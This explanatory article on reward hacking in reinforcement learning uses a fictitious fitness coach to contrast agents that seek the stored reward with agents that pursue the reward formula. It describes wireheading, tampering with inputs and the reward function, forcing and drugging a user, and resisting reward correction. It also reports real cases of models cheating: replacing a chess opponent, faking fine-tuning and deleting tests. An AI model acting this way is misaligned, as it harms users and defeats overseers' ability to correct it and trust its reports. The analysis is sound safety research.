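# Bad outcomes and bad motivations in a reinforcement learning agent rewarded on health metrics

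## What does it mean to reward an agent on health metrics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. The program tries something, receives a number, and shifts towards the behaviour that preceded higher numbers, without being shown the right action for each situation. Programs that learned this way have matched or beaten the best human players at Go, chess and poker, where the result of the game determines the reward.

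Outside games, a designer has to find something to measure. A program meant to improve a person's health could use data from a wearable tracker, such as daily steps, hours of sleep or resting heart rate. None of these is health itself, but designers use them because health changes slowly. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person's overall cardiovascular health after six months, which is known far too late to help the program judge whether this afternoon's reminder to go for a walk was a good idea. A reward function that uses a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants is called a *proxy reward*.

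### The parts of a reinforcement learning system

The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and everything it interacts with, including the user, is its *environment*. At each decision point, the agent receives an *observation*, which is the information it gets about the environment, and then takes an *action*. For example, HeartSteps, the case study in the survey by Gazi and colleagues, uses phones and wearable devices to encourage walking. Researchers have deployed it four times with different groups of American adults, including people with stage 1 hypertension (moderately high blood pressure). Its observations can include the time of day, the weather, and the person's location and recent activity. Its action is to send either a walking suggestion or nothing.

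The *reward function* is the designer's rule for turning the agent's inputs into a number. In the second and third HeartSteps deployments, this rule took the logarithm of the person's step count over the 30 minutes after each decision. It added an estimate of later benefit, which the researchers had computed from the first deployment's data.

The *stored reward* is the number that reaches the learning algorithm. Normally it equals the reward function's output, and many accounts of reinforcement learning call both "reward". But the reward function is typically a piece of code, and its output has to be carried to the learning algorithm. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where they call the number the agent receives the "observed reward". They also distinguish it from the intended reward, which would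 encourage the task the designer had in mind.

Training usually aims at more than the next reward. The *return* is the total of all rewards from now on, with later ones commonly counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more the distant future matters.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often expressed as probabilities. The second and third versions of HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1, so that the program would continue to try both sending and not sending, and the researchers could compare the results.

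Finally, the *value function* is the agent's estimate of future reward, which it uses to choose between plans. Newcomers often confuse it with the reward function, which the designer writes. The agent learns its value function from experience, and the estimates can be badly wrong early in training.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

HeartSteps has only two options and a narrow purpose. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, considers much more ambitious systems. Silver and Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that AI has come to rely too heavily on human data. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then commonly refine them with rewards that reflect a human rater's opinion of an answer. They call this prejudgement. For example, an expert decides whether a piece of health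 advice is good before anyone has followed it. They argue that an agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

Their alternative is the *grounded* reward, a signal that comes from the environment as a consequence of the agent's actions. They list more than twenty candidates, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and health metrics.

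In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user gives the agent the goal "improve my fitness", and the reward function might return some function of the user's heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. Silver and Sutton don't specify how to combine these three signals. The reward function could itself be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. If the user asked for help with Spanish instead, the reward would be based on Spanish exam results. User feedback could correct the reward function over time.

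*Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes a health agent that would follow a user's sleep, activity and eating habits over many months and plan ahead. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, it could consult a world model, a learned simulation of how the environment responds, to predict how each recommendation would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. Steven Byrnes explains in a critical reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that agents planning this way generally use a learned value function to judge a complex plan before carrying it out. The reward function scores the plan only after it has run, and that score then corrects the value function.

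Parts of such a coach already exist. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, developed mainly at Google Research, that turns resting heart rate, daily steps, sleep duration and weekly minutes of more intense activity into a "health age" in years. A world model predicts how that age would change over 12 weeks under different habits. The system ranks the candidate plans by predicted improvement, with allowances for effort and safety, and a language model writes up the coaching plan. This is planning rather than reinforcement learning, since the system does not learn from what users do with its advice. The researchers have so far tested it only on past participants' records. Still, it combines much the same wearable signals into one score and searches for behaviour that improves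 that score.

### A fitness coach with a wearable tracker

A simpler coach is easier to reason about. Suppose that a person wears a tracker on her wrist and that an agent on her phone sends her suggestions during the day: take a walk at lunch, go to bed by eleven. The agent receives the tracker's readings and her replies. Once a day, the reward function computes

R = steps/10,000 + hours of sleep/8 − |resting heart rate − 60|/60

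with every quantity as the tracker recorded it. The coach is fictitious and so are its numbers, including the weights in the formula.

On an ordinary day the tracker records 9,000 steps, 7.2 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 66 beats per minute. The reward is then

R = 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7

For comparison, the 2,780 people on whom Lee and colleagues evaluated their system averaged 7,405 steps, 7.12 hours and 68.2 beats. A day with those readings would score about 1.49.

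The formula sets exchange rates between the three signals, whether or not the designer thought about them. An extra hour of sleep adds 0.125 to the reward, the same as 1,250 extra steps or a resting heart rate 7.5 beats per minute closer to 60. These exchange rates aren't based on any medical finding. Because the last term uses an absolute value, a resting heart rate of 54 lowers the reward as much as one of 66, although in a keen runner the lower rate may reflect good training. The step term has no upper limit, so with eight hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 60, the reward is 2.0 for 10,000 steps and 2.2 for 12,000.

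It helps to follow the number 1.7 into the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of ordinary days has a return of 1.7/(1 − 0.9) = 17. An agent in the middle of training does not have this figure. Say that its value function puts the return from an ordinary day at 15. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, compares this estimate with the reward that has just come in plus the discounted estimate for the next day, here another ordinary one:

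1.7 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.2

The old estimate was 0.2 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm corrects a tenth of this error, raising the estimate to 15.02. In many designs, the same error also makes the agent more likely to repeat that day's suggestions in similar circumstances. Thousands of such corrections shape the agent's behaviour. The stored reward, the 1.7 in the sum, is the only term that does not come from the agent's own estimates.

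### From the person's health to the stored reward

A chain of causes connects the woman's health to that correction:

health ↔ activity → tracker readings → reward function's output → stored reward → update to the agent

The first arrow points both ways, because regular walking improves health over months, and poor health quickly changes what a person does and how her body behaves. Someone with flu, for example, walks less, sleeps badly and has a faster pulse. The agent's suggestions enter the chain at her activity, and the update at the end of the chain changes which suggestions she gets next.

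| Link | On the ordinary day |
|---|---|
| Health | Reasonably good; no single number captures it |
| Activity, with sleep and pulse | She walks about 9,000 steps, sleeps a little over seven hours, and her heart beats about 66 times a minute at rest |
| Tracker readings | 9,000 steps; 7.2 hours; 66 beats |
| Reward function's output | 1.7 |
| Stored reward | 1.7 |
| Update to the agent | The value estimate rises from 15 to 15.02, and similar suggestions become more likely |

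Some of these links are more reliable than others. The stored reward is a copy of the reward function's output, so the two numbers are identical when the software works. The tracker's readings follow the woman's activity closely, though with some error. The link to health is the weakest. Lee and colleagues tested how much their health age adds to a forecast of who will develop hypertension, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease when the forecast already uses age, sex and body mass index. They used the concordance index, which measures how often a model ranks people's risks in the right order and is 0.5 for pure guessing. Adding health age raised it from 0.6485 to 0.6541. The wearable signals therefore carry information about future illness, but they improved the forecast only slightly.

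In ordinary operation, though, the links move together. Suppose the agent suggests a lunchtime walk and the woman takes an extra 1,000 steps, which is probably good for her. The tracker records 10,000 steps, the formula gives 1.8, the algorithm receives 1.8, and the update makes the agent more likely to suggest lunchtime walks. An agent would have had reason to send that suggestion whether its goal was her health, her being active, a high step count on the tracker, a high output from the formula, or a large number where the learning algorithm looks up its reward. Over a year of such days, agents with any of these goals could send the same messages and receive the same rewards.

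The agent could therefore have any link in the chain as its goal, and we could not tell which from its record on ordinary days. Anyone deciding whether to leave such a coach running needs to know whether the agent is pursuing the reward itself, however that comes about, or a high value of the designer's formula applied to its inputs. They also need to know whether what the agent brings about is good for the woman who wears the tracker.

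## Why does knowing what the agent wants not tell us whether the outcome is good?

Two agents could run the same fitness coach and differ only in their goal. The goal of a *reward-seeking agent* is a high stored reward, however the number comes about. The goal of a *function-pursuing agent* is a high value of the reward function as now written, applied to the agent's inputs. An agent "wants" one of these things in the sense that it predicts where each available plan would lead and picks the plan that scores highest on that quantity, which implies nothing about feelings.

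Neither quantity is the woman's health, so either agent could help her or fail her. Let a good outcome be one in which her health improves because of what the agent does. A bad outcome is anything else, from serious injury to a coach that has simply stopped coaching. Two goals and two outcomes make four combinations:

| The agent's goal | Good for the woman | Bad for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| High stored reward | Useful coaching, because coaching is the best available way to a high stored reward | Wireheading: the agent overwrites the stored reward and neglects her |
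| High value of the function as written | Intended behaviour: useful coaching, because it raises the formula's value | Specification gaming: the tracker counts steps that she never took |

*Wireheading* means setting the stored reward directly, bypassing the reward function and its inputs. *Specification gaming* means scoring high on the reward function as written in a way the designer did not intend. It includes *input tampering*, which means feeding the function readings that no longer reflect the world. *Intended behaviour* means scoring high by doing what the designer wanted.

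A reward-seeking agent can also do good, though this remaining cell has no standard name. An employee who cares only about her pay may do excellent work if her pay depends on it. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes a similar agent that wants a person to press a reward button and would do a great deal of useful work for a press, at least until it could seize the button or manipulate the person. Someone who knows only the other three examples could easily conclude that wanting reward leads to bad outcomes, because the only reward-seeking agent among them is the one that wireheads.

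Wireheading also differs from reward-seeking in that it is an act rather than a motive. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* defines it as tampering directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. A function-pursuing coach could do this by accident, for example by corrupting the file that holds the reward while clearing out the phone's storage. A reward-seeking coach that cannot reach the file will never do it. The table therefore shows where each act typically belongs, and an agent with either goal may game the formula or coach as intended.

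### Four plans for the fitness coach

A coach that can only send messages has few ways to go wrong. To see how the two goals differ, suppose the agent has become far more capable and can order equipment, direct other people and machines, and change files on the phone. Its formula, R, is still steps/10,000 plus hours of sleep/8, minus a small penalty for a resting heart rate away from 60.

One of the agent's options is the ordinary coaching that earned 1.7. In a reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes points out that an agent rewarded on these signals could instead attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user into endless cardio training and drug her to sleep. The agent could also ignore the woman and write a large number into the place where the learning algorithm reads the reward.

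| Plan | Tracker readings | R | Stored reward | Effect on the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 9,000 steps; 7.2 hours; 66 beats | 1.7 | 1.7 | Her health improves |
| Tracker on a shaking machine | 60,000 steps; 6.4 hours; 66 beats | 6.7 | 6.7 | No benefit |
| Forced exercise and drugged sleep | 40,000 steps; 8 hours; 60 beats | 5.0 | 5.0 | Serious harm |
| Overwriting the stored reward | 3,000 steps; 6.4 hours; 72 beats | 0.9 | 1,000 | No benefit |

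The shaking machine runs during the day and the woman wears the tracker at night, so the sleep and pulse readings are her own. The formula gives 6.0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 6.7, nearly all of it from steps that nobody took. Forced exercise gives 4.0 + 1.0 − 0 = 5.0, and every reading is accurate. While the agent overwrites its reward, nobody encourages the woman to walk or go to bed, so the formula gives only 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.9, and the reward of 1,000 comes from the overwriting instead.

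For the first three plans, R and the stored reward are equal, so the two agents rank those plans in the same order. Their rankings differ only in where they place overwriting, which comes first by stored reward and last by R. Coaching, the only plan that helps the woman, comes third by R and last by stored reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating a plan every day multiplies each figure by ten, so looking further ahead does not change either ranking.

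### Changing what the agent can do

Now keep both goals fixed and vary the circumstances.

| Case | Circumstances | Function-pursuing agent | Reward-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only coaching is possible | Coaches | Coaches |
| 2 | Everything is possible except overwriting | Uses the shaking machine | Uses the shaking machine |
| 3 | Coaching and overwriting are possible; the shaking machine and force are not | Coaches | Overwrites |
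| 4 | Overwriting is impossible, and an overseer sets the stored reward to −10 whenever the agent uses the shaking machine or force | Uses the shaking machine | Coaches |

In case 1, the coach on the phone can only send suggestions, as at the start, and useful suggestions are the best way to raise both numbers. In case 2, the shaking machine yields 6.7 by either measure, and both agents choose it.

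Case 3 could arise if the woman wears a tracker that only she can unlock, and the agent cannot coerce her but can still access the phone's files. The function-pursuing agent values coaching at 1.7 and overwriting at 0.9, so it coaches. The reward-seeking agent also values coaching at 1.7 but values overwriting at 1,000, so it overwrites.

In case 4, an overseer reviews each day's events and replaces the stored reward with −10 if the agent has cheated or used force. The reward-seeking agent's best plan is then coaching, which earns 1.7. The overseer does not change the formula, which still returns 6.7 for a day on the shaking machine. The function-pursuing agent uses the machine despite the −10, because it pursues the formula's output rather than the stored reward. This assumes that its goal stays the same. In a real system, the −10 would also enter the agent's training and might eventually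 change what it pursues.

The function-pursuing agent benefits the woman in cases 1 and 3 but not in cases 2 and 4. The reward-seeking agent benefits her in cases 1 and 4 but not in cases 2 and 3. Either goal can therefore lead to a good outcome or fail to, and we can't say in general which agent she should prefer. She is better off with the function-pursuing agent if her tracker is secure and the phone's files are not, and with the reward-seeking agent if an alert overseer controls the stored reward.

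A designer can also change the outcome by correcting the reward function. DeepMind (2020), in a post on specification gaming, placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum according to how correct the specification was. One agent, which was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, learned to flip the red brick over instead, and this is at the undesirable end. The desirable end includes move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised expert commentators and turned out to be very strong. Both programs found an unforeseen way to score well, but a high score in Go means winning the game, which is exactly what the designers wanted.

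### Three mistaken inferences

An agent that does not want reward can still cause bad outcomes. The function-pursuing agent does not want reward in any of the four cases, yet in case 2 it puts the tracker on the shaking machine. The woman is better off with that machine available, because if she locked the tracker to her wrist while the agent could still use force, its best plan would be forced exercise and drugged sleep, which scores 5.0 against 1.7 for coaching. The danger comes from the formula, which ranks injuring her above coaching her, and an agent that pursues the formula for its own sake will follow that ranking.

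In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. When language models later began to cheat on programming tasks, people asked him whether this had proved him wrong. He replies in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that his argument was about agents that pursue the signal for its own sake, not about specification gaming. So Turner could be entirely right about reward-seeking, and agents could still do great damage by gaming the objectives their designers wrote.

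His reply also bears on a second inference, that an agent must want reward if it games the metric. Turner calls the cheating observed in language models "basically pure specification gaming", such as writing a program that returns the expected answer for each test instead of solving the problem. In case 4, the agent that games the formula gives up reward by doing so, receiving −10 when it could have had 1.7, while the reward-seeking agent doesn't game the formula. But gaming doesn't show that an agent is indifferent to reward either, since the reward-seeking agent in case 2 also uses the shaking machine.

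A record of good behaviour does not show that an agent wants the right thing, although this is perhaps the most tempting of these inferences because such a record is what a user normally has to go on. In case 1, both agents have a spotless record. In case 4, the agent with the spotless record would abandon the woman as soon as it gained access to the file with its reward. Neither agent wants her to be healthy, which is what she would consider the right thing to want.

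### An exchange about "harmless but useless" agents

People who work on these questions make such mistakes too. In the comments on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, a reader suggested that developers might have to solve specification gaming before they could build extremely capable AI. Otherwise, they would get systems that write convincing papers with no real results, or code that earns reward but doesn't work, and progress would stall. The reader contrasted AI that competently pursues goals we don't want with "reward hacking/wireheading that fails to take over the world".

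Byrnes answered that the reader seemed to regard reward hacking as "harmless but useless", and that it was a broader category than wireheading. His counterexample was an agent that forces a user into endless cardio. This is reward hacking because the agent receives reward the whole time she is captive, and keeping a person captive takes considerable competence. He guessed that the reader was thinking of a familiar failure in language models. Developers often train these models against a learned imitation of human ratings, with a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If they remove the penalty and optimise hard, the model finds harmless and useless outputs that get absurdly high ratings, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over.

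The reader conceded the point about real-world danger, but added that reward hacking might lead to wireheading-type behaviour by default, unless someone found general tools against specification gaming. That prediction about which kind of failure will be common may be right, but it doesn't make the other kind harmless. The shaking machine, forced exercise and overwriting all count as reward hacking in Byrnes's sense, and one of the three seriously injures the woman.

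### How "reward hacking" came to cover several things

The reader's confusion comes partly from the phrase "reward hacking". Turner traces it to a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, which he thinks already covered two different behaviours: trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, which is defined by a motive, and finding unintended ways to produce high-scoring results, which is defined by an act.

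Later definitions left motives out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward function with a true one that captures what the designer wants, and call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true one. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. In symbols, for any two policies π and π′,

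if J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), then J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. The coach's formula clearly fails this condition. Moving from coaching to the shaking machine raises R from 1.7 to 6.7 and takes away the benefit to the woman's health. Overwriting doesn't violate the condition, however, because it lowers R from 1.7 to 0.9. If we take the formula as the proxy, then, wireheading isn't an example of reward hacking in this sense. It becomes one if we take the stored reward as the proxy.

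Cassidy Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) also defines reward hacking by its results. The reward is a proxy for the true objective within some range of behaviour, but pursuing it outside that range makes the system worse at that objective. The step count fits this definition well, because it reflects how active the woman is while she wears the tracker but not once the tracker is on a machine.

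By 2025, many people were using the phrase in yet another sense, for language models cheating on a task that someone had just given them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects such cases. In one, researchers at Palisade told models to win at chess against a powerful program, and some models replaced their opponent with a dummy version. In another, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked a model to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the program did. The model changed the program so that it skipped the fine-tuning, copied a finished model and added random noise to make the result look trained.

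The model receives no reward in tests like these. METR acknowledged this in a footnote, which a commenter quotes under the forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. METR followed common usage and called any such cheating reward hacking, but it regarded the behaviour as evidence that the model had learned to cheat for reward during training.

In 2025, Byrnes objected on *steve2152's Shortform* to people using "reward hacking" for the lies and cheating of OpenAI's o3 model in ordinary use. He defined reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning by strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want, and ordinary use has no such reward. The cheating might have come from reward hacking in training. It might also have come from training that never rewarded cheating but made the model so single-minded about results that it cheated later.

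Zach Stein-Perlman replied by quoting Anthropic's statement that one of its models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had developed a habit of special-casing tests through reward hacking in training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to that explanation for o3, though he still thought it wrong for a customer to say that the model had "reward-hacked" a programming problem. He also asked what to call it when a customer writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and the model deletes the tests, which earns it no reward and disobeys the only specification it has.

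One commenter, Kei, wanted a broad term for this kind of behaviour, whether or not it happens during reinforcement learning. Rauno Arike proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using the broader "specification gaming" for satisfying the letter of any objective, including a written request, while missing its point.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a similar distinction using new names. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens when training reinforces behaviour that scores highly but that the developers did not want. To identify it, we need to know which reward function the model was trained on. *Task gaming* happens when a model cheats on a task described to it in words, and we can recognise it without knowing anything about the model's training.

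Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming can each occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter people because its training rewarded flattery, which involves no cheating on a task. Researchers have also produced task gaming by training a model on documents about reward hacking. For the coach, the shaking machine would be misspecified-reward exploitation if the agent learned the trick during training because it scored 6.7. After training, when nothing computes a reward any more, the agent would be task gaming if the woman asked for help reaching 10,000 steps and it edited her step log.

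In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes describes specification gaming and reward hacking as close to synonyms, but notes that the definition of reward hacking has "drifted a bit in the past year or so". The post also includes an earlier passage of his in which wireheading is a special case of both. A report that a model "reward hacked" may therefore mean that it exploited a flawed reward in training, cheated on a request or tampered with its reward, and we can't infer from any of these whether the model wants reward.

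### Does a dangerous agent give the "same result" either way?

In another exchange under his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes came close to saying that an agent's motive hardly matters if we can see that it is dangerous. A commenter asked whether reinforcement learning produces agents that know what reward looks like and plan to get it, or agents with a collection of learned attractions and aversions. Byrnes answered that this depends on the setup, and referred the commenter to his longer discussion in *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025). But he thought his argument did not depend on the answer. He wrote that an AI might be callous because callousness seems to it the proper way to be, or because it is explicitly thinking about the reward signal, with the "same result" in both cases.

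In case 2, he is right. Both agents use the shaking machine, both receive 6.7, and the woman gets nothing from either. If we took the machine away and left them the option of force, both would injure her in the same way. But the remark is wrong in case 3, where only the function-pursuing agent coaches her, and in case 4, where only the reward-seeking agent does.

Byrnes was talking about an AI that is already callous, and his argument concerns agents that plan well enough to get around their programmers. Such an agent would overcome a locked tracker or an overseer who can give it a reward of −10. Without those obstacles, the function-pursuing agent uses the shaking machine and the reward-seeking agent overwrites its reward, and neither act helps the woman. His remark is therefore most plausible for very powerful agents.

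For agents that we can still contain, the motive determines which safeguards work. A tamper-proof tracker and protection against force are enough to make the function-pursuing agent coach people, but they won't stop the reward-seeking agent from overwriting its stored reward. An overseer who controls the stored reward can keep the reward-seeking agent from cheating, but can influence the function-pursuing agent only through further training. A designer who guesses the motive wrongly could install an ineffective safeguard and believe that the problem is solved.

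### Agents that want neither

An agent may also have neither goal. One commenter on Turner's essay suggests that models such as o3 want to "solve the task", by their own rough sense of what counts as solving it, which can include tampering with the code that tests their work. Yet the commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. This goal overlaps with both reward-seeking and function-pursuing but is not the same as either.

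The coach could have picked up something simpler, such as a tendency to suggest lunchtime walks, because those suggestions preceded high rewards throughout its training. This would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a learned goal fits the rewards seen in training but departs from the reward function in new situations. If the woman broke her ankle, the coach might keep suggesting walks she couldn't take, even when a reminder to go to bed early would have raised both the formula's result and the stored reward more.

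An agent that wanted her to be healthy would also fit neither row of the table. It would turn down the shaking machine, with its reward of 6.7, and the overwritten reward of 1,000. If she had flu, it would tell her to stay in bed, even though every 1,000 steps she didn't take would lower both the formula's value and the stored reward by 0.1.

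## Where is the line between wanting the reward and wanting what the reward function measures?

A reward-seeking coach wants a high stored reward. It is less clear what it means for a function-pursuing coach to want "what the reward function measures", because the designer meant the formula R to measure walking and sleep, but R receives only readings. Researchers who have tried to define the distinction between the two coaches exactly treat the gap between the readings and the actual walking and sleep in different ways.

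### Dewey's two decision rules

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives an early formal version of the two motives. The agent takes actions and receives observations until some last step, m. The complete record of both is a *history*, h, and in reinforcement learning each observation includes a reward. In simplified notation, a *reward maximiser* chooses the action a with the highest value of

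Σₕ P(h | past, a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

Here P(h | past, a) is the probability the agent assigns to the history h, given everything that has happened so far and the choice of a. The rewards r₁ to rₘ are those in h from now until the last step. Σₕ sums the products over all possible histories, so the whole expression is the total reward the agent expects to receive.

An *observation-utility maximiser* chooses the action with the highest value of

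Σₕ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

where U, the utility function, is a fixed rule that gives each history a score. A reward maximiser predicts which numbers will reach it. An observation-utility maximiser predicts its observations and works out the score itself.

We could build the coach in this second way by having U add up R over the readings in each history. Suppose the coach is considering whether to suggest a lunchtime walk. It predicts a 60% chance that the woman takes an extra 1,000 steps, which gives R = 1.8, and a 40% chance that she ignores the message, which gives R = 1.7. The expected score for the day is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.7 = 1.76. A reward maximiser also expects a stored reward of 1.76, as long as the software stores R's output correctly. The two rules give different answers only for plans that would make the stored reward differ from R's output.

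The rules also overlap. If U adds up the rewards recorded in h, the observation-utility maximiser is a reward maximiser. Dewey held that one can write any agent in observation-utility form. Whether an agent with a utility function pursues reward therefore depends on which entries in the history the function uses.

Dewey thought that reinforcement learning could only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Such an agent might serve human goals as a means to reward, but he did not expect this to last once the agent was at least as intelligent as a human.

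### Three routes to a high reward

Everitt and colleagues study the same problem with *causal influence diagrams*. These are drawings in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. For the coach, three such paths matter:

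- action → the woman's activity → readings → reward
- action → where the tracker is → readings → reward
- action → the reward function's code → reward

The designer wants the coach to use the path through the woman's activity. Using the path through the tracker's position is input tampering, and using the path through the code is *reward function tampering*. In their paper, Everitt and colleagues also use the second term for tampering with the function's output, so it would cover overwriting the stored reward, which this reference calls wireheading.

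A diagram can rule out a reason for an agent to tamper, but it can't prove that the agent has one. For example, an agent whose reward function already returns the maximum in every situation gains nothing by changing it, even though the path exists in the diagram.

### An offer to rewrite the formula

To remove the reason for function tampering, the paper develops an idea that it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent judges all future situations by the reward function it has now. A standard agent at time k maximises the expected value of

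R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. With *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent instead maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The only change is that every Θ is now Θ_k, the settings in force when the agent makes its decision.

Suppose a coach can only send messages, and someone offers to replace its reward function R with one that returns 1,000 a day whatever the readings are. A standard agent compares the stored reward of 1.7 a day for coaching with the 1,000 a day after the change, and accepts. An agent that judges the offer by the current R sees no gain, because changing the code doesn't add any steps or minutes of sleep to the readings.

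Whether this agent would refuse the rewrite depends on how it predicts its own behaviour. After the rewrite, it would judge plans by the new function, which scores every plan 1,000, so it would have no reason to go on coaching. Without coaching, the woman's day scores 0.9 by today's R, the same as when the agent neglects her to overwrite its reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take changes to their goal into account from agents that plan as if they would keep their present goal.

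| How the coach judges the offer | Refuse, per day | Accept, per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By future stored reward | 1.7 | 1,000 | Accepts |
| By today's R, expecting its later self to stop coaching | 1.7 | 0.9 | Refuses |
| By today's R, ignoring the change in its later self | 1.7 | 1.7 | Indifferent |

The foresight that makes a coach refuse also gives it a reason to resist its designer. Suppose the coach can use the shaking machine, which scores 6.7, and the designer wants to install a better formula that would make it coach instead, which scores 1.7. By today's R, the correction would lower its score by 5.0 a day, and a coach that foresees this would try to prevent it. A coach that ignores the change in its later self has no such reason to resist.

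The paper shows the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard agent does best by making both rewarding and collecting both. An agent that protects its current reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to that function neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

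These results rest on several assumptions, including that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the woman could read R on her phone and disliked what she saw, even a coach that judges by today's R might rewrite it to stop her from deleting the app. According to the paper, the design also still has to be turned into practical algorithms and tested where tampering is possible.

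Even if all of this works, the design does nothing about the other two paths. A coach that judges every plan by today's R still ranks the shaking machine and forced exercise above coaching. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### How to classify the shaking machine

Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* divides these failures into four:

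| Gao's category | What the agent does | For the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Brings about a state of the world that scores highly but that the designer did not want | Forces the woman to exercise |
| Input tampering | Makes the reward function see what it would see in a desirable state | Puts the tracker on the shaking machine |
| Function tampering | Changes the reward function | Makes R return 1,000 for any readings |
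| Wireheading | Tampers with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm | Overwrites the stored reward |

Gao describes specification gaming as "caring about the real world in the wrong way" and the other three as "not caring about the real world". The first description fits forced exercise, in which the woman really does take 40,000 steps. The second is a little loose, because the shaking machine and the tracker are also parts of the real world, and a coach that uses them has to arrange them carefully. It would be more exact to say that this coach doesn't care about what its readings are supposed to measure.

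The shaking machine is the hardest of the four to place. Gao's list separates it from specification gaming, but Everitt and colleagues call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", and this reference does the same. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement process and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. The shaking machine fits that definition. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* describes an AI tasked with raising air pressure, and classes it as clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter or modifies the wire leading into the counter. The shaking machine interferes earlier, before the sensor has recorded anything.

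These researchers draw the boundaries in different places because they want to group problems with similar solutions, not because they disagree about what would happen to the woman. None of them was writing about a tracker on a shaking machine. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* separates wireheading from other reward hacking on the ground that better reward specification addresses only the latter. But a designer could also address the shaking machine through the specification, for example by having R ignore readings that no human body could produce.

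A second difficulty is explaining why using the shaking machine counts as tampering at all, since the tracker's motion sensor reports the motion correctly. Everitt and colleagues note that, similarly, when an agent holds a picture in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore define input tampering by the relationship between the readings and the *task-relevant features* of the world, which here are the woman's steps. An agent tampers when it pushes that relationship outside the range that the designer intended.

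One test for input tampering is whether the reading would change if the woman took another 1,000 steps. It would rise by about 1,000 if the tracker were on her wrist, even on a day of forced exercise, but wouldn't change if the tracker were on the shaking machine. So the machine is input tampering and forced exercise is not, but only because we have decided that her steps are the feature that matters. If the designer only wanted the tracker to move, the machine would do what the designer wanted.

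### Which inputs?

This is why saying that an agent pursues "a function of its inputs" is ambiguous. The same formula gives different rankings depending on what we put into it. Suppose that on the day of the shaking machine, the woman takes 3,000 steps herself, sleeps 6.4 hours and has a resting heart rate of 66.

| What goes into R | Coaching | Shaking machine |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker's readings | 1.7 | 6.7 |
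| Her actual steps, sleep and pulse | 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.0 |

A coach could pursue R as a function of the readings or as a function of actual steps. Both kinds of coach could be called function-pursuing, and both get 1.7 on a normal day, but only the first uses the machine. In this report, "function-pursuing" means the first kind, because the code receives readings as its inputs.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes a similar distinction between agents that assign utility to states of the environment, to their observations, or to their own internal states. It points out that many toy examples fit more than one description. If each observation matches exactly one state of the environment, then wanting the observation and wanting the state lead to the same behaviour. The shaking machine breaks that match, because we can no longer infer from a reading of 60,000 how far anyone has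 walked.

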